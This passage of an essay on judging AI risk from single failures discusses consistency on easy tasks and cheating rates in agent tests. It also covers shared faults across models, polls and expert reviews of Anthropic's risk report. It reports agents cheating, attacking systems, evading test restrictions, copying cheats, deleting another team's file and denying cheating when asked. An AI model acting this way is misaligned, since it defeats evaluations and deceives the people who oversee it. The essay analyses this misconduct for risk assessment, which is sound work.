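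Neither figure is the chance that Claude will misbehave for an ordinary user, since the institute gave it a hacking task with the usual safeguards off, and the large search covered many tests unrelated to hacking. A hospital that wants an agent for scheduling would learn more from a few hundred scheduling runs than from either figure.

### What failures at easy tasks reveal

People often share screenshots of an advanced AI model failing at something a child could do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) turned these failures into a test in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected widely shared examples from social media, identified the skills involved and wrote new questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

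The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it and that a failure would seem absurd. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one starting question and three close variations.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations of the same question. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4 percent.

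A silly mistake by one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it can't do difficult work. The top five models found a correct answer in every family when they had several chances, so their problem was inconsistency. Such a mistake looks like a sign of general weakness because of human projection, the habit of assuming that AI struggles where people do.

Consistency matters a great deal when nobody checks a model's work. Suppose an automated job has ten easy steps, and a model gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. Someone who sees a screenshot of a model miscounting mugs may be right not to let it count warehouse stock unsupervised, even if they are wrong to conclude that it is stupid.

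Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual tasks than with text tasks. Miscounting objects in a picture should therefore lower expectations of a model more on other picture tasks than on arithmetic.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People on social media similarly select which answers to share, but the test, unlike a screenshot of one failure, also records the models' correct answers.

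### When other systems share the fault

In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about one algorithm's mistake expected similar mistakes from other algorithms, partly because they thought algorithms were much alike. Whether they were right depends on what the systems have in common.

Copies of one model share its faults. If a human employee misreads a contract, a colleague may still read it correctly, but a thousand copies of a model all have the same weaknesses. This is only partly true of two products that use the same model under different names. Each company can add its own instructions, tools and safety filters, so a fault in the model may show up in one product and not the other.

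AI models can differ greatly in how often they cheat. Someone who saw Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat repeatedly in Gray Swan's tests and assumed that all agents cheat as often would overestimate Astra's rate by a factor of almost 80. Knowing a model's developer predicts its cheating better than knowing only that it is an AI, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the prediction is still far from reliable, because the cheating rates of Google DeepMind's models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

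Training probably explains much of this variation. The UK institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's models mostly cheated by attacking other systems or searching the internet, while Anthropic's tended to get around the test environment's restrictions.

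In other respects, AI models are more alike than people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had 105 models give one-word examples of a category, such as a fruit. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers, compared with 36 percent of people's. These questions have no wrong answers, so the result shows shared habits rather than shared faults. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found that the language models it tested made remarkably similar reasoning errors.

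Models can also lack the same knowledge. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), all 30 models missed the same 362 everyday-knowledge questions, 4.2 percent of the total. If each model had missed half the questions at random, the chance of all 30 missing a given question would have been about one in a billion. Some of the overlap comes from hard questions, such as one about the color of the label on a particular Belgian beer. The overlap was 7.2 percent in programming, 0.6 percent in history, and zero in mathematics.

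It is therefore reasonable to expect some rival chatbots to share a gap in one chatbot's everyday knowledge, but much less reasonable to assume that they share its tendency to cheat.

Contact between systems is another reason to generalize from one failure. In Vaid's experiments, agents mostly copied a cheat even if it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with no record of earlier work in front of them, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company that catches one agent cheating therefore has good reason to check the agents that shared its work, even if they had behaved well until then.

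### From small cheats to severe harm

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that cheating on ordinary tasks is a warning about situations where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this argument. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Vaid also found that cheating carries over to new problems, though the original and new problems were both low-stakes.

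How much one small cheat should worry people depends on how often harmless models cheat as well. Suppose that one model in 1,000 would cause severe harm if it had the opportunity, and that such a model is five times as likely as the others to cheat on a small task. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the change:

odds after the cheat = 5 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 1 in 200

The probability that the model is dangerous rises from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Someone who concluded that it was probably dangerous would be badly wrong, but so would someone who ignored the failure, because a fivefold increase in the chance of a catastrophe could justify expensive precautions.

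A model must also be able to cause severe harm, and safeguards must fail to stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misaligned models into eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. A cheat in a file-storage task is relevant to only some of these claims. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow larger, and no incident with today's models can rule that out.

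### What opinion polls can show

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent held this view.

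The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. The gap isn't evidence that the public overreacts to failures, because the question was about AI's overall effect, including jobs and medicine, and people who work on AI have their own reasons to think well of it.

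Quinnipiac's polls also allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins between the March and September polls. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed since March. If the disclosures had greatly alarmed the public, we might expect a larger change.

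But the comparison is weak. Many respondents may never have heard of the break-ins, and a break-in at a software company has little to do with most people's daily lives. Good news about AI during the same months could also have offset the bad. Another question in the September poll gives slightly better evidence. Even after a summer of stories about AI agents breaking into companies, 52 percent of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

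None of these questions measures how well people judge risk, because researchers can't score an answer like "somewhat concerned" as right or wrong. A better survey would ask a question with a known answer, such as how often a named model cheats in Gray Swan's test. Researchers could show one group a story about a single cheat, show a second group the same story with the number of test runs, and show a third group neither. Comparing each group's estimates with the measured rate would show whether the story made people more accurate and whether adding the number of runs helped.

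### When experts disagree

In its review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR disagreed with Anthropic less about the level of risk than about the evidence for it. The review therefore gives less support than it seems to for the argument that the public can hardly be wrong about the risk if experts can't agree on it.

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. It had previously rated the risk "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewing the report for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling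 out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

If a model is safe because of good training, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, the risk will grow as its abilities do. Two experts can therefore agree that today's risk is low and still make quite different forecasts for two years from now. An ordinary person who worries about future AI may also agree with them about today's risk.

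The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The internal report also contained examples that the public version left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even people outside the company who reasoned carefully were therefore relying on evidence that made the monitoring look better than the reviewers thought it was.

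A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed the same pattern. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

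Expert disagreement is a good reason to be unsure about severe future harm, but some questions about AI failures can be answered without knowing the chance of a catastrophe, such as whether Grok cheats more often than Astra. Evidence from Gray Swan's test contradicts the belief that all AI agents cheat equally often.

### Reacting too little

People can also underreact to a failure. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants revised their estimates of an assistant only about half as far as they should have, even though they saw the correct answer after every round. Outside a laboratory, people often wouldn't see the correct answer. When a model cheats successfully, the job looks finished, and Constantin reports that most of the models in the UK tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

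Learning how little a headline reveals could make people worse at judging AI risk. A reader who knows that almost any model will cheat at least once in 1,000 runs might dismiss every story about cheating, including one about a model that cheats half the time. When a story omits the rate, it is better to look for it than to assume it is low.

People may also dismiss failures that happen to do no damage. If the agent in Gray Swan's example deletes the other team's file and someone has a backup, the team loses a few minutes. Without a backup, the team might lose weeks of work and the story might reach the news. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so both are equally good evidence that it will do it again. In the collection of user reports, about 79 percent of the incidents caused either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent caused severe harm, so anyone who looks only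 at the severe incidents ignores most of the evidence about what agents tend to do.

A good record can also be misleading. If a system has run 1,000 times without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, because a system with that rate would complete 1,000 runs without a serious failure about 5 percent of the time. One user might never notice a failure rate that low, but a company that runs the system a million times a day could have about 3,000 serious failures daily.
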